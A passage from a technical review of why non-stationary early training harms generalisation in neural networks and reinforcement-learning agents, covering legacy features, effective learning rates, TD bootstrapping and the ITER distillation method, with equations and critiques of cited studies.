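Experiments with distorted pictures agree with the first prediction. Achille and colleagues found that early training on pure white noise did much less damage than early training on blurred photographs. Unlike noise, blurred photographs contain some information about the later pictures, enough to teach the network features that ignore fine detail. At the other extreme, Pawlak found no measurable loss after early training on pictures with altered brightness, which presumably teach nearly the right features. Lee and colleagues tested only part of this range. When their ResNet-18 started with all the pictures, its final test accuracy fell steadily from 81% to 75% as the share of random labels in the first phase rose from none to half. They reported no results for higher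 shares, so it isn't clear from their work whether accuracy recovers when the early labels are almost worthless.

Whether early training does lasting damage can depend on the network's width. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, trained simple networks of different widths on small pictures of digits, clothes and Japanese characters. Some networks started on the real task and others on pictures with fixed random labels. In the second phase, all of them trained mainly on the real task, but every fourth update still used random labels. Starting with random labels caused a lasting loss of accuracy on the real task in narrow networks, but had almost no effect on the widest ones.

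Harwani and Zheng also measured reuse by comparing the hidden units most active on the random-label data at the end of the first phase with those most active on the real task at the end of the second. The overlap was greatest in narrow networks and generally shrank with width, as did the harm, although the overlap among the top 1% of units rose again in the largest networks. This supports the idea that networks reuse what they already have. It conflicts with the prediction that useless early learning is harmless, at least for small networks, which may have to reuse old units because they have few others. Igl and colleagues' ResNet-18 could fit its whole training set almost perfectly, so it was probably closer to the wide networks. Overlap also doesn't prove that features were reused, since a unit can be highly active in both phases while responding to different things.

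### How many features the network uses

To test the prediction that damaged networks use more features, Igl and colleagues passed all 10,000 test pictures through the final encoder. They stacked the representations into a matrix Φ with one row per picture and applied singular value decomposition. This finds perpendicular directions in which the representations differ and gives each a singular value that measures its strength. They treated each direction as one feature and divided all the singular values by the largest.

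If a network's values were 1, 0.1 and 0.01, nearly all the variation would lie along one direction. With values of 1, 0.6 and 0.4, all three directions would matter, and the list would have a heavier tail. Igl and colleagues found heavier tails after early training with intermediate values of f, where test accuracy was low, than after nearly useless early training or none at all. As predicted, the networks with mediocre early features had representations spread over more directions.

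This is weaker evidence than the two-phase test. The singular values don't show what a direction responds to or when the network learned it, and a network that memorised more for some other reason might look the same. Lee and colleagues counted how many directions made up 99% of the sum of the singular values and found no consistent relation between that number and final test accuracy. But they counted at the end of the first phase, and Igl and colleagues' prediction is about the representation after the second, so this result doesn't contradict it.

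### A student that copies only the answers

If the damage lies in the representation, a new network trained only on the damaged network's predictions should avoid it. Igl and colleagues used the networks from their main experiment as teachers and recorded the class each one predicted for every training image. They then trained newly initialised students on these labels alone for 1,000 epochs. The students reached the test accuracy of a network trained on undisturbed data, well above that of their teachers.

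The damaged teachers made so few mistakes on the training pictures that their predicted labels were almost identical to the true ones. Training a student on those labels was therefore nearly the same as training a new network on clean data, which makes this result less surprising. In the example of the 100 layouts, the damaged agent gives exactly the same answers as an agent that goes to the door. A student that sees all 100 layouts from the start meets the 20 exceptions before "go right" has become established.

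The experiment establishes that a student can learn from the teacher's outputs on its training data without acquiring the teacher's poor generalisation. This has little practical value for a classifier, since the true labels are available anyway. It matters more for an agent, which has no list of correct actions and could use a damaged network's outputs instead. However, the students in this experiment copied only the teacher's top choice. A student that copies all the teacher's probabilities receives more information about how the teacher distinguishes the classes, and may also pick up more of its faults.

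### Old features in an agent

None of these experiments involved reinforcement learning. Brown and Young (2026) provide a test with agents in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, although their own question was how an agent's training history affects the goals it pursues in new situations. They trained PPO agents on images of 8-by-8 mazes, rewarding them for reaching an object with a particular colour and shape. After 3 million steps, most of the agents switched to a new target object for another 3 million. Brown and Young then placed the agents in mazes with two objects, ran 100 episodes for each pair, and used the results to calculate how strongly each agent preferred each colour and shape.

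One agent learned to reach a red diamond and then a red cross. An agent trained only on the red cross strongly preferred crosses, because shape tends to guide these agents more than colour does. The two-stage agent developed a much weaker preference for crosses, and its preference for red grew stronger. Across all the two-stage agents trained without distracting objects, the second target's new feature gained much less weight if the two targets shared a feature. When they shared none, the order of the stages made no great difference.

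This is close to what the legacy-feature hypothesis predicts. The agent can still reach its reward by following red, so training does little to make it respond to the shape. In some runs the reward didn't drop at the switch, because the agent had already learned to pursue one of the new target's features. Preferences from the first stage persisted whether or not the targets overlapped, but the old features interfered with new learning only when they were still useful.

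These experiments differ in two important ways from the problem Igl and colleagues describe. The experimenters changed the target, whereas in ordinary training the data change because the policy improves. The tests also measured which option the agents preferred when either was reasonable, so they don't show a loss of performance on unseen levels.

### Updates too small to change the features

The legacy-feature hypothesis explains why old features can be harmful, but not why a long period of clean training fails to replace them. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle and colleagues propose that the effective learning rate fell as the weights grew, so the updates became too small relative to the weights. The network can then fit new data by recombining its existing features, much as a linear model would, but the features hardly change. Theorists call this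 the lazy regime, as opposed to feature learning.

Lyle and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified calculation. Suppose that each update to a hidden layer is random and perpendicular to the existing weights, and let η be the learning rate, σ the typical size of the gradient and α the factor by which the weights have grown. One update then turns the hidden features for a given input through an angle whose cosine is about

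1 / √(1 + η²σ²/α²)

If ησ is 0.5, the features turn by about 27 degrees at the original weight size, 14 degrees once the weights have doubled, and 7 degrees once they have quadrupled. These figures assume the updates stay the same size, as they roughly do with Adam.

Their main evidence comes from grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and only much later, often suddenly, starts to get new examples right. They trained small transformers (the type of network behind language models) to add two numbers below 117 and output the remainder after dividing the sum by 117. The training data was a fifth of all possible pairs, which almost every network fitted within about a thousand steps. The networks generalised quickly and consistently when their weights were periodically rescaled to their original size. Without rescaling, they generalised reliably only with strong weight decay,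 which continually shrinks the weights.

Lyle and colleagues also trained networks for up to several hundred thousand steps at a learning rate too low for grokking, then raised it. The features changed and the networks generalised when the rate was raised to 0.01, but not when it was raised to 0.001.

However, a low learning rate may only delay the change. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) reports 108 runs on similar arithmetic tasks with strong weight decay and learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.01. Whether the networks grokked depended on the arithmetic operation, and the learning rate determined only how fast they did so. If the same holds for networks with legacy features, the damage would be slow to repair at low learning rates but not strictly permanent.

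Changing the features also doesn't necessarily improve them. Göring, London and colleagues (2025) found in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* that existing theories mostly measure how much features change, not how good they become. Lyle and colleagues ran into this problem when they added a normalisation layer to their transformer. Rescaling the weights no longer led to generalisation until they also applied weight decay to that layer's scale parameters.

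In their warm-start experiments on CIFAR-10, Lyle and colleagues also measured how much the networks' features changed. They tracked changes in the similarities between the representations of different pictures, and how many hidden units switched on or off. Both measures rose and fell with the learning rate. In the second phase, the networks whose weights had grown received updates about as large as the others did, but their features changed noticeably less.

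Other attempts to shrink the weights give some support. In *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025), networks trained for 100 epochs on half the data, then 100 on all of it. In VGG-16, a large image network, ordinary weight penalties brought no advantage, but rescaling the weights gave higher test accuracy than shrink-and-perturb, the best of the other methods. However, weight growth alone is a poor guide to the damage, because Lee and colleagues found no consistent relation between weight size at the end of the first phase and final test accuracy. The distance of the weights from their starting values was a slightly better predictor.

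The results on Atari agents are harder to interpret. Lyle and colleagues trained Rainbow agents on 57 games for 200 million frames, rescaling the weights and repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate. In most games these agents beat those with a constant rate and those whose weights were periodically reset. But however many times the rate went up and down, they finished at about the same level as agents whose rate fell once over the whole run. Lyle and colleagues conclude that the benefit came largely from spending enough time at certain learning rates, not from raising the rate late in training. If stale features had been the main obstacle in these games, late increases should have helped more.

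Gains were larger in 20 games with four times the usual number of updates per step. In the first of these experiments, the agents used DQN, and the learning rate varied between 0.000001 and 0.0000625. These agents trained without weight decay or rescaling, so their effective learning rate also depended on how much their weights grew. Higher scores under such a schedule don't show that changing features caused the improvement.

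Researchers have measured features that barely change under reinforcement learning in language models. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, studied models that learn first from large amounts of text and then from rewards for correct answers to problems. They compared each trained model with a linear approximation around its starting weights θ₀:

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x)·(θ − θ₀)

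Here f₀ is the model before reinforcement learning, ∇f₀ is its gradient with respect to the weights, and θ denotes the final weights. The approximation often matched the trained model well, and the representations had changed very little, both signs of the lazy regime. In a smaller experiment, Nguyen and colleagues first trained a network on handwritten digits, some much more common than others, then rewarded it for naming digits correctly. The more uneven the first dataset, the longer the network took to learn the rare digits and the fewer of its weights changed. In both cases the early data came from a separate training phase rather than the agent's own inexperienced play, so the findings may not carry over to an agent that learns a game from scratch.

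### Telling the two explanations apart

The two explanations are compatible. Legacy features could survive because a low effective learning rate keeps them in place. Recovery after an increase in the learning rate fits both explanations, because large updates overwrite old features regardless of what preserved them. In the example of the 100 layouts, the agent makes no mistakes in training, so its gradient is close to zero and a slightly higher learning rate would barely change the network. The agent could learn "go to the door" only after an update large enough to disrupt "go right", which would temporarily reduce its training performance.

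An experiment could test whether warm-started networks generalise badly because their relative updates are small or because they keep legacy features. The experimenter would give a fresh network artificially large weights. In a network with suitable normalisation, multiplying the random starting weights leaves the outputs unchanged but lowers the effective learning rate. The experimenter could match that rate to the rate of a warm-started network and train both on clean data. If small relative updates are the whole problem, the fresh network should generalise just as badly. If legacy features are the cause, it should do better, because it has none.

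The reverse experiment would shrink a damaged network's weights to their original size and restore the original learning rate. If the network still didn't recover fully, something other than the effective learning rate must be impairing it. Lyle and colleagues ran a similar test, with mixed results. In their standard setting, restoring the original rate was enough. In some settings with different learning rates for different layers, the network recovered fully only when the second phase of training used a higher rate than the first, and a tenfold increase worked best. In those settings, features learned from data were apparently harder to overwrite than the random features the network started with.

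A third approach is to keep the effective learning rate equal and vary only how relevant the early data are. Igl and colleagues' two-phase test varied relevance, and the drop at intermediate relevance supports the legacy-feature explanation. But the weights may have grown by different amounts between conditions, so the effective learning rates may not have been equal. The network also had no batch normalisation, so the formula for the effective learning rate would hold only loosely.

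The maze agents should be better matched in weight size. They all trained on their first target for 3 million steps with the same algorithm, so there is little reason to expect large differences. Yet how well they learned the new feature of the second target depended on whether the two targets had something in common. A lower effective learning rate should have slowed new learning in both cases, so reuse of old features is the more likely explanation, at least in training runs this short.

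## The mathematics of learning from the agent's own value estimates

Early in training, an agent's data come from the states its barely trained policy reaches, and its critic's targets depend on the critic's own poor estimates, which is called bootstrapping. In their 2022 paper, Lyle and colleagues attribute the damage to the targets. Their mathematical analysis keeps the policy and the mix of states fixed, so any change during training must come from bootstrapping.

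Learning from bootstrapped targets is called temporal difference (TD) learning because the agent corrects its estimate for one moment using its estimate for the next. The comparison in the analysis is with Monte Carlo learning, which uses complete observed returns.

### Smooth and jagged values

Suppose that the environment has a limited number of states and the agent keeps a separate value for each one in a table. The transition matrix P^π has a row for every current state and a column for every possible next state, and each entry is the probability of that move under the policy π. Multiplying P^π by a list of values V replaces each state's value with the average value of the states that come next. The correct values V^π therefore satisfy

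V^π = R^π + γP^πV^π

where R^π lists the expected immediate rewards and γ is the discount factor.

An eigenvector of P^π is a pattern of values v that keeps its shape under this averaging, so that P^πv = λv for some number λ, its eigenvalue. If λ is 1, each state has the same value as the average of its successors. If λ is −1, the expected value flips its sign at every step. Lyle and colleagues measure how much a value function varies from one moment to the next by

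ρ(V) = Σₓ |V(x) − E[V(x′)]|

where x′ is the state that follows x. They call V smooth if ρ(V) is small. For an eigenvector, ρ equals (1 − λ) times the sum of its absolute values, so the smoothest eigenvectors have eigenvalues near 1. Smoothness in this sense concerns time and not appearance. Two frames on either side of a door between game levels may look nothing alike, yet they are one step apart.

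In a constructed example, an agent alternates forever between states A and B, earning 1 point at each visit to A and nothing at B, with γ = 0.99. The correct values are 50.25 for A and 49.75 for B, which are close because an agent in either state will soon be in the other. The eigenvectors of the transition matrix are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 1, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue −1. The correct values are 50 times the first plus 0.25 times the second, so they are almost entirely smooth. But if the agent's estimates start at zero, its first targets are the immediate rewards, 1 and 0, which contain equal amounts of both eigenvectors.

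### Which errors disappear first

Lyle and colleagues treat training as a continuous process. Time t is roughly the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate, so with a learning rate of 0.1, ten updates take t from 0 to 1. TD learning moves each estimate towards its target:

dV/dt = R^π + γP^πV − V

Replacing R^π with V^π − γP^πV^π gives an equation for the error alone:

d(V − V^π)/dt = −(I − γP^π)(V − V^π)

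where I is the identity matrix. Now write the error as a sum of eigenvectors, with eᵢ as the amount of eigenvector i. Multiplying by P^π only rescales each eigenvector by its eigenvalue λᵢ, so each amount shrinks independently of the others:

eᵢ(t) = exp(−t(1 − γλᵢ)) · eᵢ(0)

With γ = 0.99, the exponent is −0.01t for the smooth error (λ = 1) and −1.99t for the jagged error (λ = −1). At t = 1, 99% of the smooth error remains but only 14% of the jagged error. The table shows the results for the two-state example.

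| Time t | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Smooth error left | Jagged error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 99% | 14% |
| 100 | 31.86 | 31.35 | 37% | 0% |
| 500 | 49.91 | 49.41 | 0.7% | 0% |
| Correct values | 50.25 | 49.75 | | |

At t = 1, state A appears worth two and a half times as much as B, when it is really worth 1% more. The agent has learned where the immediate reward is and almost nothing about later rewards.

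Monte Carlo learning moves V straight towards V^π, so dV/dt = V^π − V and every part of the error shrinks as exp(−t). At t = 1, 37% of each part remains, and the estimates for A and B are 31.8 and 31.4. They are too low but already in the right proportion. (Real returns are noisy, and the calculation only describes the average update.)

The training error is a poor guide to the missing smooth part. If the eigenvectors are perpendicular, the squared TD error, meaning the squared distance between the estimates and their targets, is

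Σᵢ (1 − γλᵢ)² eᵢ²

An error along the eigenvector with λ = 1 has a weight of 0.0001, and one along the eigenvector with λ = −1 has a weight of 3.96. In the two-state example, the smooth error starts about 200 times as large as the jagged one, but both contribute equally to the TD error. Lyle and colleagues also give this sum as an upper bound when the eigenvectors aren't perpendicular. This bound doesn't hold in general, because two nearly parallel eigenvectors with equal errors give almost twice the sum, but the result on convergence doesn't depend on the bound.

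### From a table to a network

Updating a network at one state also changes its predictions at other states, which Lyle and colleagues call interference. In a table, changing one state's value leaves the others unchanged. Generalisation requires some interference, because a network without any would learn nothing about states it hadn't visited. But interference doesn't guarantee good generalisation, since the changes at other states may be wrong.

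The simplest model of learning from the agent's own value estimates, or bootstrapping, replaces the network with a kernel, a fixed table K of how strongly an update at each state affects every other state. The update to the value estimates V is then K(R^π + γP^πV − V). Most kernels and networks spread updates between similar inputs, so they learn smooth functions most easily. In ordinary supervised learning, they therefore learn the broad pattern first and the exceptions later. With bootstrapping, the learner has to fit the exceptions first because the targets don't yet contain the broad pattern.

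Lyle and colleagues tested part of this argument on random walks over randomly generated graphs. They used a kernel built from the 20 smoothest eigenvectors and trained it on a random subset of the states. Training on more states improved predictions for the remaining states when the targets were the true values, but not when the targets contained only the 20 least smooth components of those values. Targets computed from only a few steps ahead gave a similar result.

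A real network also changes its features as it learns, and a fixed kernel can't represent that. To cover it, Lyle and colleagues looked at the side effects of taking steps of finite size. If L(θ) is the squared TD error with the targets held fixed, halved by convention, then training with step size α behaves roughly as though it were minimising

L(θ) + (α/4)‖∇L(θ)‖²

plus a correction because the targets move too. The extra term penalises steep gradients. (The 2022 paper prints this penalty with the wrong sign. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, a doctoral thesis with a fuller version of the analysis, has the right one.) When neighbouring states have very different targets, an update that raises the prediction at one is likely to spoil the prediction at the other. A network can avoid this by keeping the two states apart internally, and the penalty should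 favour such solutions because they are less sensitive to individual steps.

This is the least secure part of the argument. According to the thesis, the effect on interference is hard to calculate for a deep network. According to an appendix to the 2022 paper, the correction seems at first to favour more agreement between successive states, not less. The case that TD learning makes networks treat states separately must therefore rest mainly on measurements.

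### Measuring how far an update spreads

Lyle and colleagues sampled a set of transitions from an agent's experience. For each transition i, they applied one training step to a copy of the network and recorded how much the prediction changed at every sampled state j:

A_ij = V_θᵢ(xⱼ) − V_θ(xⱼ)

Here θ denotes the weights before the step and θᵢ the weights after it. The update rank is the number of singular values of this matrix that exceed a tenth of the largest. Updating one state in a lookup table changes only that state's prediction, so the table's update rank equals the number of sampled states. If every update changes all the predictions in the same pattern, the update rank is 1.

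Suppose there are three states and each update changes its own state's value by 1. If it also changes the other two values by 0.9, the singular values are 2.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the update rank is 1. If it changes them by 0.1, the singular values are 1.2, 0.9 and 0.9, and the update rank is 3.

The first measurements used the deep Q-network algorithm (DQN), which learns a value for each action and has no separate policy network. On Atari games with frequent rewards, the update rank started low and had risen considerably after 5 million frames, by which point the networks were updating their predictions much as a lookup table would. C51, a variant that predicts the whole distribution of returns, behaved similarly. Agents that received no reward kept a low update rank throughout, as the theory predicts, because their targets never become jagged.

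The low update rank in the no-reward comparison could be due to either the targets or the data. Without rewards, the agent has nothing to optimise, so its policy, and with it the mix of states it visits, should also change less.

A comparison within a single agent gets closer to separating them. Lyle and colleagues trained PPO and DAAC on ten levels of each Procgen game. PPO's actor and critic share most of their network, while DAAC, introduced by Raileanu and Fergus (2021) in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, gives them separate networks. DAAC's actor and critic learn from experience collected by the same policy but have different objectives. Early in training, the critic had the highest update rank in every game. In several games, including BigFish, Heist and Miner, keeping the critic's gradients out of the actor's network also gave the actor a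 clearly lower update rank early on.

Because the actor and the critic see states from the same stream, the changing mix of states alone can't explain why they differ. This is the paper's best evidence for blaming the value targets, but it has weaknesses. Lyle and colleagues calculated the critic's update rank from changes in value and the actor's from the size of changes in action probabilities, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable. They also ran only four random seeds. In some games the actors overtook DAAC's critic later in training, so the difference there doesn't look permanent.

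Update rank is also an indirect measure of generalisation. As Lyle points out, it is measured on training levels, and a network may behave differently on levels that look unlike them. A lower rank is not always better, since a randomly initialised network has a low update rank but has learned nothing about the game. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) links collapsing rank in a different matrix to the loss of a network's ability to learn new tasks.

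### Why the policy should suffer less

The actor in a policy-gradient method such as PPO learns from advantages, so it never has to fit the jagged early values. Policy gradients are noisy, but Lyle and colleagues see no reason for noise to discourage interference as jagged targets do.

The actor depends on the critic for its advantages, but the advantage formula cancels most of any error that is similar in successive states. If the critic underestimates every state by 50 points and γ is 0.99, the error in r + γV(s′) − V(s) is 50 − 0.99 × 50, or half a point. The actor can therefore learn something useful long before the critic's value estimates reach the right overall level.

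PPO's critic also relies less on bootstrapping than the basic equation assumes. Its targets usually average over predictions made one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on, with weights that decline by a factor κ. The same derivation then gives a convergence rate of

(1 − γλᵢ) / (1 − γκλᵢ)

With the common choice of γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.95, 85% of the smooth error and 36% of the jagged error would remain at t = 1, compared with 99% and 14% for one-step targets. The imbalance is much smaller but remains. Most of the generalisation experiments on Procgen use PPO or related algorithms, so the worked figures for one-step TD learning overstate the problem for the agents in those experiments.

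Separate networks can improve results on unseen levels. Raileanu and Fergus report that after 25 million steps, DAAC had a test score of 17.8 in BigFish, against 3.7 for PPO. The scores were 36.4 and 24.9 in StarPilot, while the gap was smaller in Ninja, at 6.8 and 5.9. But Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG), which periodically trains the policy's network to predict values as well, scored higher than DAAC in StarPilot, at 47.2, so value targets evidently don't always harm the policy.

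Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement* *Learning*, offer another reason for the difference between actors and critics. They measured how much a representation reveals about which training level the agent is playing. On Procgen, giving PPO separate networks raised this quantity by 35% in the critic and lowered it by 20% in the actor, compared with a shared representation. They also proved that the generalisation gap is at most

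√(2D² · I / |L|)

where I is the information that the actor's representation carries about the level, |L| is the number of training levels and D is the range of possible returns. This is only an upper limit, so less information allows a smaller gap but doesn't ensure one.

Garcin and colleagues say the difference comes from what a value depends on. In their example, an agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The right action depends only on whether the current part is defective, but the value also depends on how many parts are still to come, which differs from level to level. A critic can therefore predict values better by recognising individual levels, even when its targets are perfect. This would also be true under Monte Carlo learning, so we can't confidently attribute the high update rank of DAAC's critic to bootstrapping.

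### Bootstrapping against complete returns

The most direct test of the theory is to train the same algorithm with both kinds of target. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) did this in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, using agents that carry boxes to marked squares on a grid. In one task, the agents trained with three boxes, one of which was always already in place, and then had to move all three at test time. They had seen every start and every goal during training, but never paired as they were in the test.

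Bortkiewicz and colleagues ran two algorithms, DQN and C-learning, with both TD and Monte Carlo targets. DQN with TD learning had almost no generalisation gap, and both versions of C-learning had fairly small ones. The Monte Carlo version of DQN did badly, probably because it explored poorly. In a harder task, agents learned to move boxes between neighbouring quarters of the grid and then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. DQN with TD learning was nearly perfect with one box, while the two Monte Carlo methods tested had large gaps. With four boxes, DQN's success rate also fell to zero. In the three-box task, a larger network made more difference than the choice between TD and Monte Carlo.

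These results count against any general claim that bootstrapping harms generalisation. They are a weaker test of Lyle and colleagues' mechanism, which depends on frequent rewards making the early targets jagged, because the DQN agents received a reward only when all the boxes were in place. The agents also didn't have to cope with new artwork or layouts. They had to recombine familiar situations, and passing values from state to state is useful for that.

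Bad targets can harm generalisation even in a network that didn't help produce them. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) trained agents on simulated robotics tasks and held out some transitions for testing. With small networks, larger training batches lowered the TD error on the training data but could raise it on the held-out data. Fu and colleagues then trained a second, passive critic to fit the main critic's targets without influencing the agent. Passive critics of every size had a higher held-out error when the targets came from a small main network, but even the smaller ones did well when the targets came from a large one.

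This supports the idea that the targets cause the problem, but the proposed mechanism is close to the opposite of Lyle and colleagues'. Fu and colleagues think that small networks can't separate their predictions for different states, so improving one prediction makes others worse. They think larger networks generalise better because they have less of this interference. The held-out transitions came from the same environment and policies as the training data, which may be why the two studies reach different conclusions. Reducing interference could well improve predictions for familiar kinds of states but worsen them for new ones.

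Theory has also moved beyond fixed kernels. In *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (November 2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues proved that imperfect bootstrapped targets can teach a small network useful features. Their agent acts at random in a specially constructed environment with H stages. Each observation consists of d numbers, and the correct values depend on unknown quadratic combinations of them. As in practice, the network makes only one update before its targets change. Apart from errors from sampling and network size, and shifts that affect all actions equally, its prediction error still shrinks exponentially in K/(Hd), where K is the number of updates.

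The proof shows that targets can be informative before they are accurate. But we can learn little from it about early damage, because the construction leaves out the conditions that would cause such damage. Each stage has its own network, so errors at one stage can't affect the features at another. In the multi-stage result, the earlier stages give no reward and all predictions start at zero, so the networks for those stages keep their starting weights until a useful signal arrives from the later stages.

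A changing mix of data can evidently harm a network without any bootstrapping. In the image experiments of Igl and colleagues, the growing dataset, whose labels were always correct, did more damage than either kind of false label. The claim that bootstrapping, and not data collection, causes the harm is therefore too strong. The comparison of actors and critics makes it plausible that value targets add to the harm in agents, but nobody has measured how much the changing data and the value targets each contribute.

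### From slow learning to lasting damage

The convergence formula by itself predicts no permanent harm. Since γ is below 1, the factor 1 − γλᵢ is positive for every eigenvector, so all the errors eventually vanish. TD and Monte Carlo learning end up with the same table of values.

The formula also assumes a fixed policy, equal training on all states and a diagonalisable transition matrix, meaning that any value function can be written as a sum of the matrix's eigenvectors. Many games do not meet the last condition. In the earlier example of four rooms in a row, the agent can never go back, and the transition matrix has too few eigenvectors to describe every value function. Information about distant rewards still arrives late, because it has to pass back one room at a time, but learning no longer divides neatly into fast and slow components.

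The damage lasts only if early jagged targets still affect the network after the targets have improved. Lyle and colleagues tested this in a toy experiment by training networks to fit rapidly oscillating sine waves and then a value function. The networks fitted the value function at the training states but made erratic predictions between them. Early jagged targets can therefore affect how a network later interpolates between training states. However, the sine waves were artificial, and real TD targets become smoother gradually, which gives the network more opportunity to adjust.

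The analysis also doesn't explain why later training fails to repair the features. The 2025 work on grokking by Lyle and colleagues suggests that growing weights make the updates too small to replace features learned earlier. In the combined account, bootstrapping supplies jagged targets, the network learns features that treat states separately, and a falling effective learning rate preserves those features. There is some evidence for each step, but no experiment has followed all three in one agent.

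One way to do so would be to record an agent's experience and train two new critics on it in the same order. The first would start with bootstrapped targets and the second with complete returns, and both would finish on identical targets. If the first critic predicted values less accurately on unseen levels, the changing mix of states couldn't be the reason, since both would have seen the same states. Repeating the experiment with the weights held at their original size would show whether the falling effective learning rate makes the difference last.

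## Moving the policy into a fresh network

If early training leaves a network with poor features but good outputs on its training data, an agent could keep the outputs and discard the network. New image classifiers trained only on the predictions of damaged ones did not inherit the damage. In 2020, Igl and colleagues applied this idea to agents in Iterated Relearning (ITER), which repeatedly distils the agent's policy into a network with fresh random weights. In distillation, one network, the student, trains to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher.

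Running reinforcement learning on the agent's latest data with a new network would be simpler than distillation, but those data come from a skilled policy and mostly show what follows the actions that policy favours. For example, an agent that has learned to open doors rarely walks into the wall beside one. A new network, which has not yet learned to avoid the wall, would find little evidence about walking into it, so it could overrate that action and never be corrected. Distillation avoids this problem because the teacher provides a target for every action in every recorded state, so the student can learn to give walking into the wall a probability of 1% without trying it.

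### The steps and the loss

ITER begins with an ordinary agent and then repeats a cycle:

1. Train the current network with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Igl and colleagues used PPO.
2. Create a student network with fresh random weights.
3. Distil the current network, now the teacher, into the student.
4. Discard the teacher and put the student in its place.
5. Return to step 1.

One replacement isn't enough, because the data and targets begin to shift again when reinforcement learning resumes. But each student starts with data from a fairly competent policy, so its data change much less than if it had started with data from a beginner. Igl and colleagues recommend replacing the network as often as possible, as long as each student has time to match its teacher.

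During distillation, the student minimises a sum of four terms:

L = α_π·L_π + α_V·L_V + L_PG + λ_TD·L_TD

The terms L_π and L_V make the student copy the teacher. Writing T for the teacher and S for the student, they are

L_π = E[Σₐ π_T(a|s) · log(π_T(a|s) / π_S(a|s))]

L_V = E[(V_T(s) − V_S(s))²]

where E is the average over states that the teacher visits. L_π is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies give every action the same probability. If the teacher chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and the new student gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.37. L_V does the same job for the value estimates.

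L_PG and L_TD are reinforcement learning objectives for the student's actor and critic, calculated from the teacher's experience:

L_PG = −E[log π_S(a|s) · ρA]

L_TD = E[ρA²]

Here A is the advantage r + γV_S(s′) − V_S(s), and ρ is the ratio π_S(a|s) / π_T(a|s), which corrects for the teacher having chosen the actions. The update treats ρ and V_S(s′) as constants, and in L_PG it treats the whole product ρA as a constant. In practice, Igl and colleagues used PPO's versions of both objectives.

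These two terms are there because the copy is never perfect. A student could match its teacher closely on average and still make a few expensive mistakes, and the agent's score would drop when the student took over. The reinforcement learning terms push the student to correct the errors that cost reward. The weights α_π and α_V start at 1 and 0.5 and shrink steadily to zero over each distillation phase, so the student gradually goes from copying to learning from reward. The weight λ_TD stays fixed. (For Procgen, the paper's appendix has α_V rising from 0.5 to 1 instead, which contradicts the main text.)

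Removing all non-stationarity from the distillation phase would require the teacher to stop learning and collect a new dataset for the student. This would use extra experience, so Igl and colleagues proposed two versions that reuse the teacher's training data. The sequential version stores the last N transitions and trains the student on that fixed set. The student may overfit if N is small, but a large N includes old states that the teacher no longer visits, where its outputs may have become unreliable.

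The parallel version trains both the teacher and the student on each new batch. The student's targets move a little because the teacher is still learning, but a competent teacher changes far less than a beginner. This version needs no extra memory and is easier to tune. Igl and colleagues tuned it by lengthening the distillation phase until the score no longer dropped when the student took over, and they used it for their main experiments.

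### Results on three sets of tasks

In Multiroom, the agent sees the whole grid and has to cross one to four connected rooms, opening the doors between them, to reach a goal as quickly as possible. Over twelve seeds (independent runs with different random numbers), PPO with ITER earned higher returns than PPO alone, and its advantage was greater on layouts with more rooms. Igl and colleagues suggest that agents solve these layouts late in training, when the harm from earlier non-stationarity is more pronounced. The advantage may also have been smaller on the easy layouts because they left less to improve.

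In Boxoban, the agent pushes or pulls four boxes onto four targets. It earns 1 point for placing a box and 10 for finishing the level, and loses 0.1 at every step. ITER made PPO learn much faster, again over twelve seeds. The distillation phase was long enough early on but too short after about 500 million steps, when the policy had become more complex. Doubling its length from the start slowed training. In their main run, Igl and colleagues stopped replacing the network at about 500 million steps.

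Neither task has held-out levels, so there is no generalisation gap to measure. Both generate a new layout for every episode from a very large set, and the agent trains and tests on that same set. Since it can't memorise so many layouts, an agent that generalises better should learn faster, as Igl and colleagues expected. But agents can also learn faster for many other reasons.

Procgen tests generalisation directly, because agents train on 500 levels of each game and then play unseen ones. Igl and colleagues added ITER to PPO and to their own earlier method, IBAC-SNI, which restricts the information in the network's representation and adds noise selectively. All the agents used weight decay. ITER raised the average score on unseen levels in both cases, so these forms of regularisation had not already removed whatever problem ITER addresses. Each run used 250 million frames on each of three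 graphics processors. Distillation began after 50 million frames per processor and took 70 million each time, so the network could be replaced twice, at 120 and 190 million.

In Climber, ITER raised the score on unseen levels but not on training levels. This is the expected result if the network's representation was damaged but its behaviour on training levels was not. In BigFish, ITER raised both scores, so it must have helped the agent learn the game as well as generalise to unseen levels.

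The amount of evidence is a little unclear. Igl and colleagues write that they used five games, but they name six: StarPilot, Dodgeball, Climber, Ninja, Fruitbot and BigFish. Their appendix lists Fruitbot as excluded. They report five seeds per game for the averaged results but two for the individual games. They chose games in which PPO was known to have a large generalisation gap and to make some progress on unseen levels. This was sensible because each run took four GPUs about a day, but ITER may help less in the games they left out.

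In further comparisons, leaving out L_PG and L_TD lowered performance, as expected. The sequential and parallel versions performed about equally well, which is harder to interpret. The sequential student has fixed data and a fixed teacher, so it should do better if the non-stationarity remaining in the parallel version matters. Perhaps the parallel teacher changes too little to do harm, or perhaps the stale data in the sequential version cancelled out its advantage. The result is also consistent with ITER working for some reason other than reducing non-stationarity.

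### Distilling an agent after training

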